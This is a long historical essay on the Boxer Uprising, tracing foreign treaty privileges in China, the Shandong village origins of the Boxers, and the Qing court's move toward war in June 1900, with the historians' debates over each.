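# The Boxer Uprising, the Eight-Nation Intervention and the Boxer Indemnity

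## Foreign power in China before 1900

The Boxer Uprising was a popular movement in north China whose members attacked Christians and foreigners between 1898 and 1900. They called themselves the Yihetuan, "Militia United in Righteousness", but English speakers called them Boxers because many of them practised martial arts. In June 1900 the court of the ruling Qing dynasty sided with the Boxers and went to war with the powers, the foreign states that held treaty rights in China. Eight of the powers sent troops: Britain, Russia, Japan, France, Germany, the United States, Italy and Austria-Hungary. They captured Beijing, the capital, in August and occupied much of the surrounding province, Zhili. In the Boxer Protocol, the settlement of September 1901, China agreed to pay an indemnity of 450 million taels of silver, plus interest, by 1940.

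The Boxers and the court both wanted foreigners to have less power in China. Whether the war achieved this depends on how much power foreigners had beforehand, which is hard to say. China was an independent state, not a colony. Its emperor appointed its governors, commanded its armies and dealt with foreign ministers as a sovereign. But his government could not raise the duty on imported cotton or try an Englishman for murder, and by 1899 it had pledged its customs revenue to foreign bondholders.

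### Ports, tariffs and courts

Before 1842 Western merchants could trade only at Canton, and only through the Hong, a small guild of Chinese merchants. The government held the Hong responsible for both customs duties and the foreigners' good behaviour (Overlach, 1919, *Foreign Financial Control in China*). Britain ended this system through the Opium War, which began after Chinese officials tried to stop the smuggling of Indian opium. The peace treaty abolished the guild's monopoly, ceded Hong Kong, required China to pay 21 million dollars and opened five cities to British residents: Canton, Amoy, Fuzhou, Ningbo and Shanghai (USC U.S.-China Institute, *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842*). These were the first treaty ports, cities where foreigners could live, trade and rent property under the supervision of their own consuls. Later treaties added many more.

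On duties, the Nanjing treaty required only a "fair and regular Tariff". Two years later, the *Treaty of Wang-Hea (Treaty of Wanghia)*, in "The World and Japan" Database, went further. It let China alter its tariff only with American consent, and it gave the Americans any privilege China granted another nation. Other powers also obtained this second provision, the most-favoured-nation clause, so when one power won a privilege by war, the rest received it without fighting. China also could not raise a duty by persuading Britain alone, because if any other power refused, the old rate would stay in force for all of them.

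The agreed rate was about 5 per cent of a cargo's value, but the schedule set a fixed sum of silver per unit for most goods, so the real rate changed with prices. Prices fell after 1842, which pushed the real rate above 5 per cent. Britain objected and secured a downward revision in the 1858 *Treaty of Tientsin* ("The World and Japan" Database). Either side could demand another revision every ten years, but the other did not have to agree. The treaty also let British merchants pay a single charge of about 2.5 per cent to move their goods through the interior without further tax. Chinese traders moving Chinese goods did not have this option and paid the likin, a provincial transit tax, at successive barriers.

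Extraterritoriality was the right of foreigners in China to be tried under their own countries' law. The nationality of the accused decided the court. A British sailor who killed a Chinese shopkeeper in Shanghai was tried by the British consul under British law, while a shopkeeper who killed a sailor was tried by a Chinese magistrate under Chinese law. The 1844 treaty left disputes between an American and a Frenchman to their two governments, "without interference on the part of China". British residents had complained, with some justification, that Chinese justice gave them no lawyer and no settled law to appeal to. But extraterritoriality also applied far inland, where a magistrate who caught a Briton committing a crime, or merely travelling without a passport, had to hand him over to the nearest consul, who might be weeks away.

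Missionaries gained more from the treaties than merchants did, at least in the countryside. The 1858 treaty promised official protection to people "teaching" Christianity and those "professing it", so it covered Chinese converts as well. The Chinese text of a French convention of 1860 then allowed missionaries to buy land and build in every province, a provision missing from the French text. Missionaries could settle in villages, while merchants had to live in the ports, and for many villagers a priest was the only foreigner they dealt with. When a convert sued a neighbour, the priest could present the case as religious persecution and bypass the magistrate by appealing to a consul or a minister. In 1899 the imperial court made this easier by granting Catholic clergy official rank.

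Those ministers lived in Beijing because Britain and France had fought a second war to put them there. The court resisted until British and French troops occupied the city in 1860. The convention that followed, printed in The Gazette, confirmed that Britain's representative could live in the city and required China to pay 8 million taels. The foreign legations, diplomatic missions a rank below embassies, were built together in one quarter near the palace.

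### The Customs under Robert Hart

In 1854, when rebellion had cut government officials off from Shanghai's trade, foreign consuls set up an inspectorate there to assess the treaty duties. It grew into the Imperial Maritime Customs, which belonged to the Chinese state although foreigners, mostly British, filled its senior posts. Robert Hart, an Ulsterman who had come to China at nineteen as a student interpreter, became Inspector-General in 1863 and still held the office in 1900. By then the service employed some 20,000 people at forty main customs houses. It also maintained coastal lights, charted the rivers and ran a postal service.

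Hart's staff calculated what each merchant owed, but merchants paid the money to bankers authorised by the Chinese government, so Hart did not hold it. The court benefited considerably because the Customs was honest by the standards of the day and became Beijing's largest and steadiest source of income. The historian Hans van de Ven accordingly presents the service as part of China's entry into a global economy. In *Globalization or Empire?*, Fitzpatrick (2024) objects that this makes the process sound more voluntary than it was. The objection is weaker for the 1860s, when the Customs mostly strengthened the court, than for the 1890s, when foreign lenders wanted a reliable income under foreign management as collateral.

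### Defeat by Japan and the loans

In 1894 and 1895 Japan beat China in a war over Korea. The *Treaty of Shimonoseki*, published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, required China to give Japan Taiwan, the Pescadores islands and the Liaodong peninsula in southern Manchuria, open four more treaty ports and pay 200 million taels. Russia, Germany and France forced Japan to return Liaodong, for which China paid another 30 million taels. Japan also won the right to open factories in the treaty ports, and the most-favoured-nation clause extended this right to every other power.

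The treaty gave China strong reasons to borrow. Unpaid instalments carried 5 per cent interest, but Japan would waive the interest if China cleared the debt within three years. Japanese troops would hold the port of Weihaiwei until China either finished paying or pledged its customs revenue for the remainder. So China raised three large foreign loans, all secured on customs revenue, and paid Japan off in 1898.

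| Loan | Lenders | Amount | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1895 | Six French and four Russian banks | 400 million francs (£15.8 million) | 4% |
| 1896 | British and German banks | £16 million | 5% |
| 1898 | British and German banks | £16 million | 4.5% |

Historians disagree about the bankers' role. Moazzin (2022), in *Chinese Bonds for European Investors*, stresses that competition among lenders let China borrow cheaply until it had no customs revenue left to pledge as security and had to accept the market's terms for the final loan. Fitzpatrick stresses that the banks worked closely with their foreign ministries. He quotes Claude MacDonald, Britain's minister in Beijing, who wanted Britain and Germany to combine against "the exclusion policy of Russia and France". These positions conflict less than Moazzin and Fitzpatrick suggest. Competition probably held the interest rate down, but the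 lenders were competing partly for political influence, and China had to deal with those that won. The debts also lasted a long time. According to Chang and Kao, in *Modern China's financial obligations and strategies, 1901–1925*, the older foreign debts still took 23.6 million taels a year of customs and likin revenue from 1902 to 1910, not counting the Boxer indemnity.

### Silver income, gold debts

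A tael was a weight of silver, a little over 37 grams, and not a coin. Different cities and offices used different taels, so merchants settling a bill had to adjust for weight and then for the purity of the metal. The treaty with Japan set its sums in Treasury taels. The Customs kept its books in the haikwan tael, which was worth slightly more, as an annex to *The British Commercial Treaty with China* (1902) confirms. The haikwan tael existed only as a unit of account, and H. B. Morse, a historian who had served in the Customs, called it "a purely fictitious and non-existent currency".

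China collected its taxes in silver but owed its bondholders francs and pounds, whose value was fixed in gold. From the 1870s, one Western country after another adopted gold while mines produced more silver, and by 1900 silver had lost more than half its value in gold. Each fall in silver raised the cost of China's foreign debt in taels. Chang and Kao give the haikwan tael's average rate as 2 shillings and 11 9/16 pence in 1901 and 2 shillings and 7 1/5 pence in 1902. A payment of £1 million therefore took about 6.75 million taels at the 1901 rate and about 7.69 million at the 1902 rate, an increase of 14 per cent.

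China did not control its tariff, so it could not raise duties to cover the difference. The fixed duties also made things worse. As silver lost value, the silver price of imports tended to rise, while the duty on each bale or barrel stayed at the amount set by treaty. Cheap silver helped Chinese exporters, whose goods cost less abroad, but the treasury bore the loss.

### Leases, spheres and the reforms of 1898

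In November 1897, after attackers killed two German missionaries at Juye in Shandong province, Germany seized Jiaozhou Bay on the Shandong coast. Russia then took Port Arthur, on the Liaodong peninsula, which it had made Japan give up three years earlier. France took Guangzhou Bay in the south. The British foreign ministry's treaty register (FCDO, 1925) lists four entries for China between 9 February and 1 July 1898. Two are leases, one enlarging Hong Kong and the other covering Weihaiwei, which the Japanese had just left. Another concerns the post of Inspector-General of Customs, and the fourth records China's promise not to "alienate" (cede to another power) any of the Yangtze region.

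Leases and spheres of interest differed in law. In a leased territory, Overlach explains, China gave up sovereign rights and the foreign state governed. A "sphere of interest" rested on a non-alienation promise like the one for the Yangtze. It gave the favoured power first claim to build railways and open mines there, to the exclusion of its rivals, but no right to govern. By 1899 Britain claimed the Yangtze valley, Germany Shandong, Russia the lands north of the Great Wall, France the southwest and Japan Fujian.

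Overlach's distinction is sound, but few Chinese newspaper readers in 1898 would have found it reassuring. European states had just divided most of Africa, where spheres had often come before annexation, and Chinese writers spoke of foreigners carving up China like a melon. Overlach concedes that some powers used railway contracts for political ends.

Fear that foreign powers would partition China gave reformers a chance at court. The Guangxu Emperor had come to the throne in 1875 as a small child. His aunt, the Empress Dowager Cixi, had governed as regent for most of the period from 1861 until 1889, when she formally retired, though officials still looked to her for direction. In June 1898 the emperor adopted the reform programme of the scholar Kang Youwei and issued a series of edicts on schools, examinations, the army and the bureaucracy. Many officials stood to lose their posts. On 21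 September, after about a hundred days, Cixi took back the government and confined the emperor to the palace grounds. She had six reformers executed and cancelled most of the edicts, although the new university in Beijing survived. Kang escaped with British help. The men now around Cixi had a new grievance against foreigners, who had sheltered her enemies.

### Five measures of control

In 1899, China had a good deal more control over some aspects of its affairs than others across territory, armed force, revenue, law and the choice of officials.

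By 1900 the Qing government had ceded Hong Kong, Taiwan and large tracts of the far north outright, and had leased out five stretches of coast. It still governed all the provinces of China proper, including those in foreign spheres of influence. It could also still refuse foreign demands. When Italy demanded Sanmen Bay, south of Shanghai, in 1899, the court refused and Italy backed down.

China was formally freer in military matters than in any other area. No treaty limited the size of its army, its purchases of weapons or its forts between Beijing and the sea, and no foreign power had a permanent garrison in the capital. Contemporary counts of China's field troops ranged from 205,000 to 360,000. Their fighting ability was uncertain, since the reform of the army after the war with Japan had barely begun.

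Foreigners controlled part of China's revenue. Treaties fixed customs rates, Hart's staff assessed the duties, and bondholders had first call on the proceeds. Creditors had also begun to claim some of the likin, a tax on goods moved within China. The land tax and the salt gabelle, the revenue from licensed salt sales, remained largely under Chinese control.

China had no legal jurisdiction over foreigners from the treaty powers. It formally kept full authority over its own subjects, but in practice its authority over Christian converts was doubtful.

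The court chose its own ministers, generals and governors. The main exception was the Customs, where both inspectors-general had been British and the post had been a subject of diplomatic notes between China and Britain since February 1898. Foreign diplomats could also press for the removal of a governor they disliked, and they would soon succeed in Shandong.

### Main events, 1897–1901

- 1 November 1897: attackers kill two German missionaries at Juye, Shandong.
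- 14 November 1897: German forces land at Jiaozhou Bay.
- 6 March 1898: Germany obtains a lease of Jiaozhou.
- 27 March 1898: Russia obtains a lease of Port Arthur.
- 9 June 1898: Britain obtains a lease of land adjoining Hong Kong.
- 11 June 1898: the Guangxu Emperor begins his reforms.
- 1 July 1898: Britain obtains a lease of Weihaiwei.
- 21 September 1898: Cixi ends the reforms and resumes power.
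- October 1898: Boxers attack Christians at Liyuantun, on the Shandong–Zhili border.
- October 1899: Boxers fight government troops at Senluo Temple.
- 17 June 1900: allied forces capture the Dagu forts, near Tianjin.
- 20 June 1900: the siege of the Beijing legations begins.
- 21 June 1900: the Qing court declares war.
- 14 July 1900: allied forces take Tianjin.
- 14 August 1900: allied forces enter Beijing and relieve the legations.
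- 15 August 1900: Cixi and the emperor flee the capital.
- 7 September 1901: China and eleven foreign states sign the Boxer Protocol.

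## From village disputes in Shandong to a mass uprising

The Boxer movement grew out of quarrels between neighbours, the best documented of which took place in Liyuantun. The village belonged to Guan county in Shandong but lay in an enclave inside Zhili, which made it awkward for either province to police. In 1869 local landowners agreed to let the village's Catholics turn a temple of the Jade Emperor, a leading god of popular religion, into a church. Other villagers objected, and the two sides fought over the site for almost thirty years. Elvin (1979), in *Mandarins and Millenarians*, says the Catholics pulled the temple down around 1887, while other accounts date the demolition as late as 1892.

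Officials approved and reversed the transfer several times. The Catholics had the advantage because their priests could appeal to foreign diplomats. Some minor gentry led the opposition until officials persuaded them to give up. Eighteen villagers, most of them poor peasants with little to lose, then took over the fight and became known as the Eighteen Chiefs. They turned to a martial artist because the courts had failed them.

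Zhao Sanduo, then in his fifties, taught Plum Flower Boxing, an old and respectable style whose schools had sometimes helped the government against rebels. He had at least two thousand followers, including many clerks and runners in county offices. Chinese Martial Studies' *Lives of Chinese Martial Artists* (2014), which draws on research by the historian Joseph Esherick, attributes Zhao's standing to his settling of disputes. A man with a grievance became Zhao's disciple, and Zhao then had to deal with it. When the Eighteen Chiefs came to him, he hesitated because he disliked their record of violence, but his existing pupils pressed him to help.

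In the spring of 1897 Zhao staged a boxing display opposite the church. Nobody used anti-Christian slogans, and he may have hoped that a show of force would be enough. The Catholics took shelter inside and refused to leave. Between 500 and 2,000 boxers then attacked the church and looted Christian homes. One person died, and the village's Christians fled. Local officials sympathised with the boxers and would have let the result stand. The villagers had won by force what they had failed to win in decades of lawsuits, but they kept it for only a few months.

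### Juye and the loss of Jiaozhou

On the night of 1 November 1897, twenty to thirty armed men broke into a German Catholic mission in Juye county, in southwestern Shandong. The resident priest, Georg Stenz, had lent his bedroom to two visiting missionaries, Richard Henle and Franz Xaver Nies, and was sleeping in the porter's room. The attackers stabbed both visitors to death, failed to find Stenz and left when local Christians arrived.

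Nobody has established who the killers were. Chinese officials called the attack a robbery, although the men took only a few clothes. The officials arrested about fifty people, convicted seven and beheaded two of them. Stenz thought all seven were innocent. He blamed the headman of a nearby village, whom he had refused to admit to the church. The headman was also quarrelling with Catholic families who refused to pay for temple feasts. Historians more often suspect the Big Swords, a local self-defence society.

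Germany had long wanted a port in Shandong and used the killings as its pretext. Its forces took Jiaozhou Bay less than two weeks later, and the lease that followed covered about 550 square kilometres. The Qing government also had to remove the governor of Shandong, Li Bingheng, build three Catholic churches at its own expense and pay the mission 3,000 taels for its losses. Germany would probably have found another pretext eventually, but the killings determined when it acted.

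The seizure also undid the boxers' victory at Liyuantun. The court wanted to give Germany no reason to push inland, so it ordered officials to settle all outstanding missionary cases in the Christians' favour. The area's Italian bishop demanded that the villagers' new temple be replaced with a church. In early 1898 Cao Ti, the acting magistrate of Guan county, found a compromise. Zhao would dismiss his followers, and in return the Catholics would build elsewhere and the boxers would be pardoned. Zhao sent his men home. But in June the Qing government overturned the agreement under pressure from the French minister, Stephen Pichon.

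Zhao was also losing control of his own side. Yao Wenqi, an itinerant potter who outranked him as a Plum Flower teacher, had joined him and took a harder line. Some of Yao's disciples wanted to overthrow the Qing. Plum Flower elders refused to take part and told Zhao to stop using their name. His group became the Yihequan, "Boxers United in Righteousness".

That autumn, soldiers searching for suspects crossed into Zhili and stole beef from Zhao's home village. Yao and the Eighteen Chiefs then kidnapped Zhao and his family to make him fight. On 24 October about 3,000 people rose under banners reading "Support the Qing, destroy the foreigners" and burned Christian homes across the area. Troops scattered them within two weeks and later executed Yao. Zhao escaped, and the authorities made little effort to find him.

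WordDisk's *Battle of Senluo Temple* dates the slogan's first use to a clash a year later, but histories based on Esherick's research place it in this rising. The slogan made the Boxers hard to classify. Chinese officials knew how to deal with rebels against the dynasty, but the Boxers declared themselves loyal to it.

### How the Boxers organised

Zhao's followers supplied a name and a slogan, but the mass movement grew from other groups, in the poor northwest of Shandong. Foreigners at the time often confused these groups with the Big Swords, or took both for branches of an ancient secret society. In *The Origins of the Boxer Uprising* (1987), Esherick traces the Boxers to the region's social conditions and popular culture, and rejects the idea that they descended from older sects opposed to the dynasty.

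The Big Swords were a more conventional organisation. Liu Shiduan, an educated man who owned about 16 acres, founded the society in southwestern Shandong in the early 1890s to protect landowners from bandits. He taught the Armour of the Golden Bell, a technique that supposedly made the body invulnerable to weapons. The society's hostility to Christians came and went. Elvin notes that it also robbed non-Christians, was at times friendly with Christians, and may have rebelled in 1896 partly over a tax on opium.

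The later Boxers were mostly young, poor and short of work. A group usually began when someone who knew the rituals started teaching them at a boxing ground, often an open space in a village. The young men recited incantations and prostrated themselves until a god possessed them, and then they leapt up and whirled their swords. Many of the gods were heroes of the operas that travelling companies performed in villages, so even a boy who had never read a book knew how they should move and speak. The young men believed that no blade or bullet could hurt them while they were possessed.

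Members demonstrated this power to recruits, sometimes by firing blanks at one another. Chinese Martial Studies reprints a 1900 magazine article by the missionary Llewellyn Davies, whose Chinese acquaintances told him they had watched men strike themselves with sharp knives without injury. Davies also wrote that in the autumn of 1899 Catholics killed ten or twelve Boxers who had attacked them near Jinan, the provincial capital. The surviving Boxers concluded that the dead men had eaten forbidden food before the fight, and their own faith grew stronger.

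Esherick found no central command over these groups, although neighbouring ones combined for attacks. Davies, by contrast, believed that senior officers directed the groups by sending cards that named a target and the number of men required. The movement spread quickly because its rituals took much less training than a traditional boxing style, and a young man who had learned them could start a group at home without a rich patron or anyone's permission.

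The lack of a central command also made the movement hard to stop. In 1898 Cao Ti could negotiate with Zhao, though Zhao could not hold his followers to a deal. A year later the Boxers had dozens of local leaders, none of whom could make promises for the others. Nobody could reliably give the Boxers orders either, as the court learned after it allied with them in June 1900.

### Two governors of Shandong

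Yuxian, a Manchu official, became governor of Shandong in early 1899. He had spent years in the province and, as prefect of Caozhou, the Big Swords' home district, had used the society against bandits. In 1896 a land dispute between two clans, one of which had turned Catholic, drew the Big Swords into attacks on Christians. Yuxian had their leader, Liu Shiduan, and his chief lieutenant beheaded but left the ordinary members alone. The society collapsed in southern Shandong.

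Yuxian tried the same method on the Boxers, but it failed. In October 1899 a band led by Zhu Hongdeng, a wandering healer who had won respect by refusing payment, fought government troops at Senluo Temple. Around this time the Boxers replaced "boxers" in their name with "militia", because the state permitted village militias but banned many boxing sects. Yuxian had several leaders executed, but new men took their places.

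Foreigners came to regard Yuxian as the movement's patron. Isaac Headland, a missionary in Beijing, reported that Yuxian had armed its members and that his son had joined. In 1927 the historian George Steiger went further and argued that the Boxers had begun as an official militia. *The Boxers, China, and the World* (Bickers and Tiedemann, 2007) traces this view through the later scholarship. The view had some basis, since in 1898 Yuxian had supported a plan to enrol Guan county's boxers in local militias under official supervision. But he also executed the movement's leaders, which he would hardly have done if he had founded it. Yuxian tolerated the ordinary members and resented the missionaries, and he badly misjudged how the groups worked.

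Foreign diplomats demanded Yuxian's removal, and on 6 December 1899 the court replaced him with Yuan Shikai, a general who commanded one of China's few modern armies. At the end of the month, Boxers killed Sidney Brooks, a British missionary, in western Shandong. Yuan brought his troops into the province and used them against the Boxers, even though the court was telling governors to be lenient with law-abiding village associations. He also held village heads and the Boxers' relatives responsible for boxing grounds. This suited the problem better than Yuxian's approach because it put pressure on every village that might start a new group.

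Yuan did not end the violence. In the spring and summer of 1900, attackers killed 290 converts in thirty or forty counties, mostly in northern and western Shandong, according to figures quoted in *Converts vs Ordinary Villagers in Late Qing Civil Trials* (Qu, 2020). They also destroyed hundreds of churches and did about 1.6 million taels' worth of damage. The killing was far worse in neighbouring Zhili, partly because Yuan had pushed some Boxers out of Shandong to places where officials were more lenient.

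But his campaign does not fully explain the move north. Elvin finds groups from the Guan county area heading towards Baoding, in central Zhili, in early 1899, months before Yuan arrived. Elvin's map also marks drought and food shortages in Zhili that year, and refugees moving north in March 1900. Zhili had large Catholic communities to attack and, by the spring, many hungry recruits. According to MIT Visualizing Cultures, senior officials in Zhili also encouraged the Boxers to converge on Beijing. In May the Boxers killed a Qing colonel sent to disperse them and tore up the railway southwest of the capital.

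### Why north China, and why 1900?

Missionary interference gave the Boxers their most immediate grievance. Qu argues that historians have underrated this grievance because the lawsuits look petty. In 1899 Joseph Freinademetz, a missionary in Shandong, asked some villagers why they had attacked their Christian neighbours. One complained that a convert had refused to pay his share for a pig that the village had killed and eaten ten years earlier. Another said that a convert's wall leaned over his land. Freinademetz decided that these were pretexts and that the villagers really wanted to make Christians renounce their faith.

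Qu thinks they may well have meant it. Villagers spent more on lawsuits than the disputed property was worth because a family's standing depended on winning. Lawsuits also let them settle quarrels without fighting. When priests began winning cases for converts regardless of the merits, other villagers lost this way of settling quarrels, and their resentment built up.

This account convincingly explains why people hated their Christian neighbours, but it explains the uprising less well, because missionaries had intervened in lawsuits across much of China since the 1860s. Their presence had provoked riots in many places, but no other anti-Christian movement grew as this one did. Elvin therefore asks why the Boxers appeared where they did and nowhere else. He argues that the boxers of the Guan county area and the Big Swords expanded into a district between them that was already suffering severe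 economic disruption. Esherick's later work weakens the claim about the Big Swords, since the state had crushed them before the main movement began.

When the Yellow River changed course in the 1850s, it flooded much of Shandong and ruined trade on the Grand Canal, the region's main commercial route. Foreign competition then hurt the market for cotton, almost the only crop that local farmers could sell for cash. In Caozhou, farmers planted so much opium around 1890 that food prices rose and poor people turned to robbery. These problems help explain why the region had so many bandits, armed societies and idle young men. But the economic decline had lasted for decades, so it cannot explain why the uprising came when it did.

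The weather fits the timing much better. The Yellow River flooded in 1898, and drought followed in 1899 and lasted into 1900. Farmers who could not plant were idle and had much to fear. Boxers told them that Christians had angered the gods and that rain would come once the foreigners were gone. Paul Cohen gives the drought the most weight in *History in Three Keys* (1997), which examines the Boxers as an event, as an experience for the people involved and as a later myth. He argues that foreigners had lived in north China for decades, while the drought was new, and notes that some Boxers went home to their fields when it rained.

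Cohen relies on Esherick for much of the story, and they disagree mainly about emphasis. To explain where the movement came from, Esherick concentrates on village society, popular religion, and the missionary and German pressure that turned boxing groups against Christians. Cohen is more interested in what people felt in 1900, and finds hunger and fear more often than a considered objection to imperialism. Cohen seems to be right about the timing, but a much worse drought in the late 1870s killed around ten million people in north China without producing anything like the Boxers. Drought led to an uprising only where people already blamed Christians for their troubles and knew a ritual that was supposed to make them invulnerable.

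It is harder to judge how far villagers feared partition. Bickers and Tiedemann stress that news from the treaty ports travelled further inland than historians once thought, and that educated Chinese worried their country would be partitioned like Poland. But some of the news was false. Elvin describes coloured prints on the walls of Shandong inns that showed the war of 1894 as a Chinese victory over Japan and all the other powers. People who believed them would not have wanted revenge for China's defeat. Villagers did know that Germany had taken a port, that a governor had lost his job and that magistrates now gave in to priests. Most of them probably experienced the threat to China through these local changes.

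### The dead of 1900

The usual estimate is that about 32,000 Chinese Christians and 200 Western missionaries died in the violence, most of them in the summer of 1900. The Chinese figure is rough. Around 30,000 of the Chinese dead were Catholics, and estimates for Protestants run from 500 to about 2,000. The missionary figure depends on who is counted. Protestant lists have at least 189 names, including children, and Catholic priests and nuns bring the total above 230. Boxers did most of the killing, although soldiers and local mobs also took part. Some Catholic villages had armed themselves and fought back, so the dead include people killed in battle as well as families who could not defend themselves.

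In Shanxi, the province west of Zhili, about 130 foreigners and 2,000 Chinese Christians died. Yuxian had become governor there in March 1900, over foreign protests. According to the traditional account, he summoned missionaries and their families to Taiyuan, the provincial capital, promising to protect them, and on 9 July had about 45 people executed in front of him at his headquarters.

Historians disagree about Yuxian's part in the deaths. The fullest description came from a Chinese convert, Yong Zheng, who said he had seen the executions. In a chapter of Bickers and Tiedemann's book, Roger Thompson points out that this account appeared nine months later, gives a suspicious amount of detail about each death and resembles *Foxe's Book of Martyrs*, a Protestant classic well known to many missionaries. He draws on Chinese official documents and missionary reports written that summer, and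 concludes that a mob killed the missionaries, probably on 14 July. Anthony Clark, in *Mandarins and Martyrs of Taiyuan* (2013), replies that the early accounts share the same basic story.

No foreigner survived to describe what happened, and someone altered part of the official Chinese record. Thompson gives good reasons to distrust the speeches and last gestures in Yong Zheng's version, but the execution may still have happened. Even if a mob did the killing, Yuxian had encouraged the Boxers in Shanxi and failed to protect people in the provincial capital. The court had him beheaded in February 1901 at the foreign powers' insistence.

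## The court's decision to fight, June 1900

By late May 1900 the Boxers were attacking converts and railways within a day's journey of Beijing, and foreign diplomats no longer trusted the court to stop them. In January the court had promised firm measures over the murder of Sidney Brooks, but Edwin Conger, the American minister, reported that the diplomats thought its later decree on lawful village societies cancelled that promise. The Office of the Historian's *List of papers, with subjects of correspondence* summarises Conger's despatches, which cover the crisis almost day by day.

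### Guards and warships

On 26 May Conger asked Washington whether he could arrange for guards. Two days later Boxers burned a railway station outside the capital, and the legations sent for troops. The Zongli Yamen, the office that handled China's foreign relations, reluctantly agreed. The first sailors and marines arrived by train on 31 May, and within days more than 400 men from eight countries were guarding the legations.

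The diplomats regarded the guards as a precaution, but the court also knew of the fleet behind them. Telegrams in *The Boxer Rebellion as reported in the UK papers* list eleven warships that reached the coast near Tianjin on 30 May alone, seven of them Russian. By 8 June Conger counted 24 off Dagu, where forts guarded the mouth of the river leading to Tianjin. British and French troops had come this way in 1860. The telegrams also reported that many Chinese soldiers were openly joining the Boxers, so the diplomats had good grounds for wanting guards of their own.

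Cixi had not yet decided on a policy. She sent senior officials to persuade the Boxers southwest of the city to disperse, and one of them, Gangyi, came back convinced the movement could be useful. When General Nie Shicheng fought Boxers along the railway, the court rebuked him. On 4 June Conger told Washington that the authorities were "unable or unwilling" to suppress the movement. He also reported that the cabinet was divided and that the soldiers sympathised with the Boxers, so both descriptions were probably true.

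Boxers cut the railway to Tianjin on 5 June. Four days later the diplomats telegraphed for more men, although the Chinese government had refused to allow them. On 10 June the British admiral Edward Seymour left Tianjin for Beijing with about 2,000 troops. Conger, who had little news from the coast, thought that 700 extra guards were on the way. The court faced a foreign column large enough to look like an invasion. Also on 10 June, John Hay, the American secretary of state, telegraphed Conger that the United States wanted only to protect American interests and would make no alliances, but this was unlikely to reassure people in the path of Seymour's column.

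Around the same time, the court put Prince Duan in charge of the Zongli Yamen, replacing the more conciliatory Prince Qing. Duan supported the Boxers and had a personal stake in Cixi's rule, because in January she had made his 14-year-old son heir apparent. Conger had expected the emperor to abdicate soon afterwards.

### Sugiyama and the Boxer boy

On 11 June Sugiyama Akira, the chancellor of the Japanese legation, went out to meet Seymour's column, which never arrived. Soldiers under General Dong Fuxiang killed him at one of the city's southern gates. The court issued edicts about the murder, but Dong kept his command. The diplomats now had to fear the regular army as well as the Boxers.

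On 12 June the German minister, Clemens von Ketteler, saw a man in Boxer dress riding through the legation quarter in a cart. He attacked the man, who escaped, and then seized a boy from the cart. The boy reportedly died in captivity a few days later, and some accounts accuse Ketteler of killing him. Within about a day, thousands of Boxers had entered the walled city, where they burned churches and killed Chinese Christians. Boxers had been gathering around Beijing for weeks and would probably have come in anyway, but the boy's capture may well have enraged them, and some accounts present their actions as revenge for him.

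The court was losing control of the capital. Legation guards shot at suspected Boxers in the streets, often without distinguishing them from other residents. On 16 June a fire set by Boxers spread through the city's richest shopping district and destroyed banks, silk warehouses and antique shops.

### The arguments at court

That day Cixi summoned the princes and senior officials to the first of four audiences in four days. Historians know about the debates mainly from accounts written after the defeat, when few officials wanted to admit they had supported the Boxers. One of the fullest is by Yun Yuding, an official who attended. Older English-language books also used the diary of a courtier called Jingshan, which the British scholar Edmund Backhouse said he had found in Beijing. Historians now consider the diary a forgery, so its scenes at court are worthless as evidence.

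Yuan Chang, a member of the Zongli Yamen, wanted the army to suppress the Boxers. He said they were rebels and that no state had ever saved itself by magic. The Boxers' magic had already failed to protect them from the guards' rifles. Xu Jingcheng, who had represented China in Germany and Russia, warned that an attack on foreign envoys would unite the powers against China. The emperor agreed with them and pointed out that China had recently lost to Japan alone, but he had held no real power since 1898.

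Prince Duan and Gangyi argued that the Boxers were loyal, brave and numerous, and that the dynasty should use them. Cixi replied that the court could still rely on the people's hearts and would have nothing left if it lost those too. She did not insist that the Boxers' magic worked, but she thought suppressing them would be difficult and unpopular while foreign troops were advancing on the capital.

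Cixi's practical point was stronger than her claim about popular support. An order to attack the Boxers might have split the army, and many Boxers were already inside Beijing. But the court had helped create this difficulty by letting the Boxers grow for months, which Yuan Shikai had not done in Shandong.

The first audience ended without a decision for war. Cixi sent two officials to ask the foreign column to turn back, but Boxers stopped them on the way. The court also ordered the army to recruit young Boxers. This might have brought them under discipline, but it also gave them the government's backing.

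### The attack on the Dagu forts

The admirals off Dagu knew nothing of this debate. They had lost contact with Seymour, and the American consul-general in Shanghai later reported that no word had come from Beijing since 14 June. On 15 June Chinese forces laid electric mines in the river. If they closed the river, they would cut the fleet off from Seymour's men and from 2,400 allied soldiers in Tianjin.

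The admirals knew about the mines but not about the decrees that the court issued the same day. One told troops to arrest and execute armed men who called for killing. Another ordered Ronglu, the most senior commander around Beijing, to send good soldiers to protect the legations. The orders did little to restore safety, but they show that the court had not yet decided to attack the diplomats.

On 16 June the admirals demanded that the Chinese hand over the forts by 2 a.m. the next day, and said they would otherwise occupy them "provisionally, by consent or by force". The American admiral, Louis Kempff, refused to take part because he had no authority to begin hostilities against China. He rightly called the planned attack an act of war.

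The garrison opened fire at about 12:45 a.m., more than an hour before the deadline. The allies had ten ships in the river and a landing force of about 900 men. Accurate Chinese gunnery badly damaged several ships, but a powder magazine exploded just as the ground assault began, and all four forts had fallen by 6:30. The allies lost 172 killed and wounded, and the number of Chinese dead is unknown.

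During the battle, two British destroyers also captured four modern Chinese destroyers, whose crews hardly resisted. In a despatch published in The Gazette, Rear-Admiral James Bruce reported giving one each to the Russians, Germans and French and keeping the fourth, which the Royal Navy renamed *Taku*, the usual English spelling of Dagu. The allies also gained a safe place to land an army, which was more useful than the ships.

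### The ultimatum that no government sent

News of the battle had not reached Beijing when the court met again on 17 June, but Cixi announced that the powers had sent her four demands. According to Yun, she read out three: the emperor must live in a place that the foreigners chose, their ministers would collect China's revenues, and they would take charge of its armed forces. Yun says Ronglu told him the fourth afterwards, which was that Cixi must give power back to the emperor.

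There is no good evidence that any power made these demands. Nothing like them appears among the subjects of the American correspondence for that month, and the genuine ultimatum of the night before concerned only the forts. Yun traces the list to Luo Jiajie, a grain-tax official in Jiangsu, who sent his son to Ronglu's house in the middle of the night with what he believed was secret intelligence. Ronglu paced until dawn, then took it to Cixi. In other accounts, Prince Duan had a secretary forge the list.

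Duan had a motive to forge the list. The fourth demand threatened his son's succession as well as Cixi's position, and nothing else was as likely to persuade her to go to war. But the list apparently reached her through Ronglu, who opposed attacking the legations and would have been an odd messenger for Duan to choose. Luo's post was also close to Shanghai, where foreign residents talked of restoring the emperor. It seems somewhat more likely that Luo took a rumour seriously than that Duan forged the list, though no surviving document proves either explanation.

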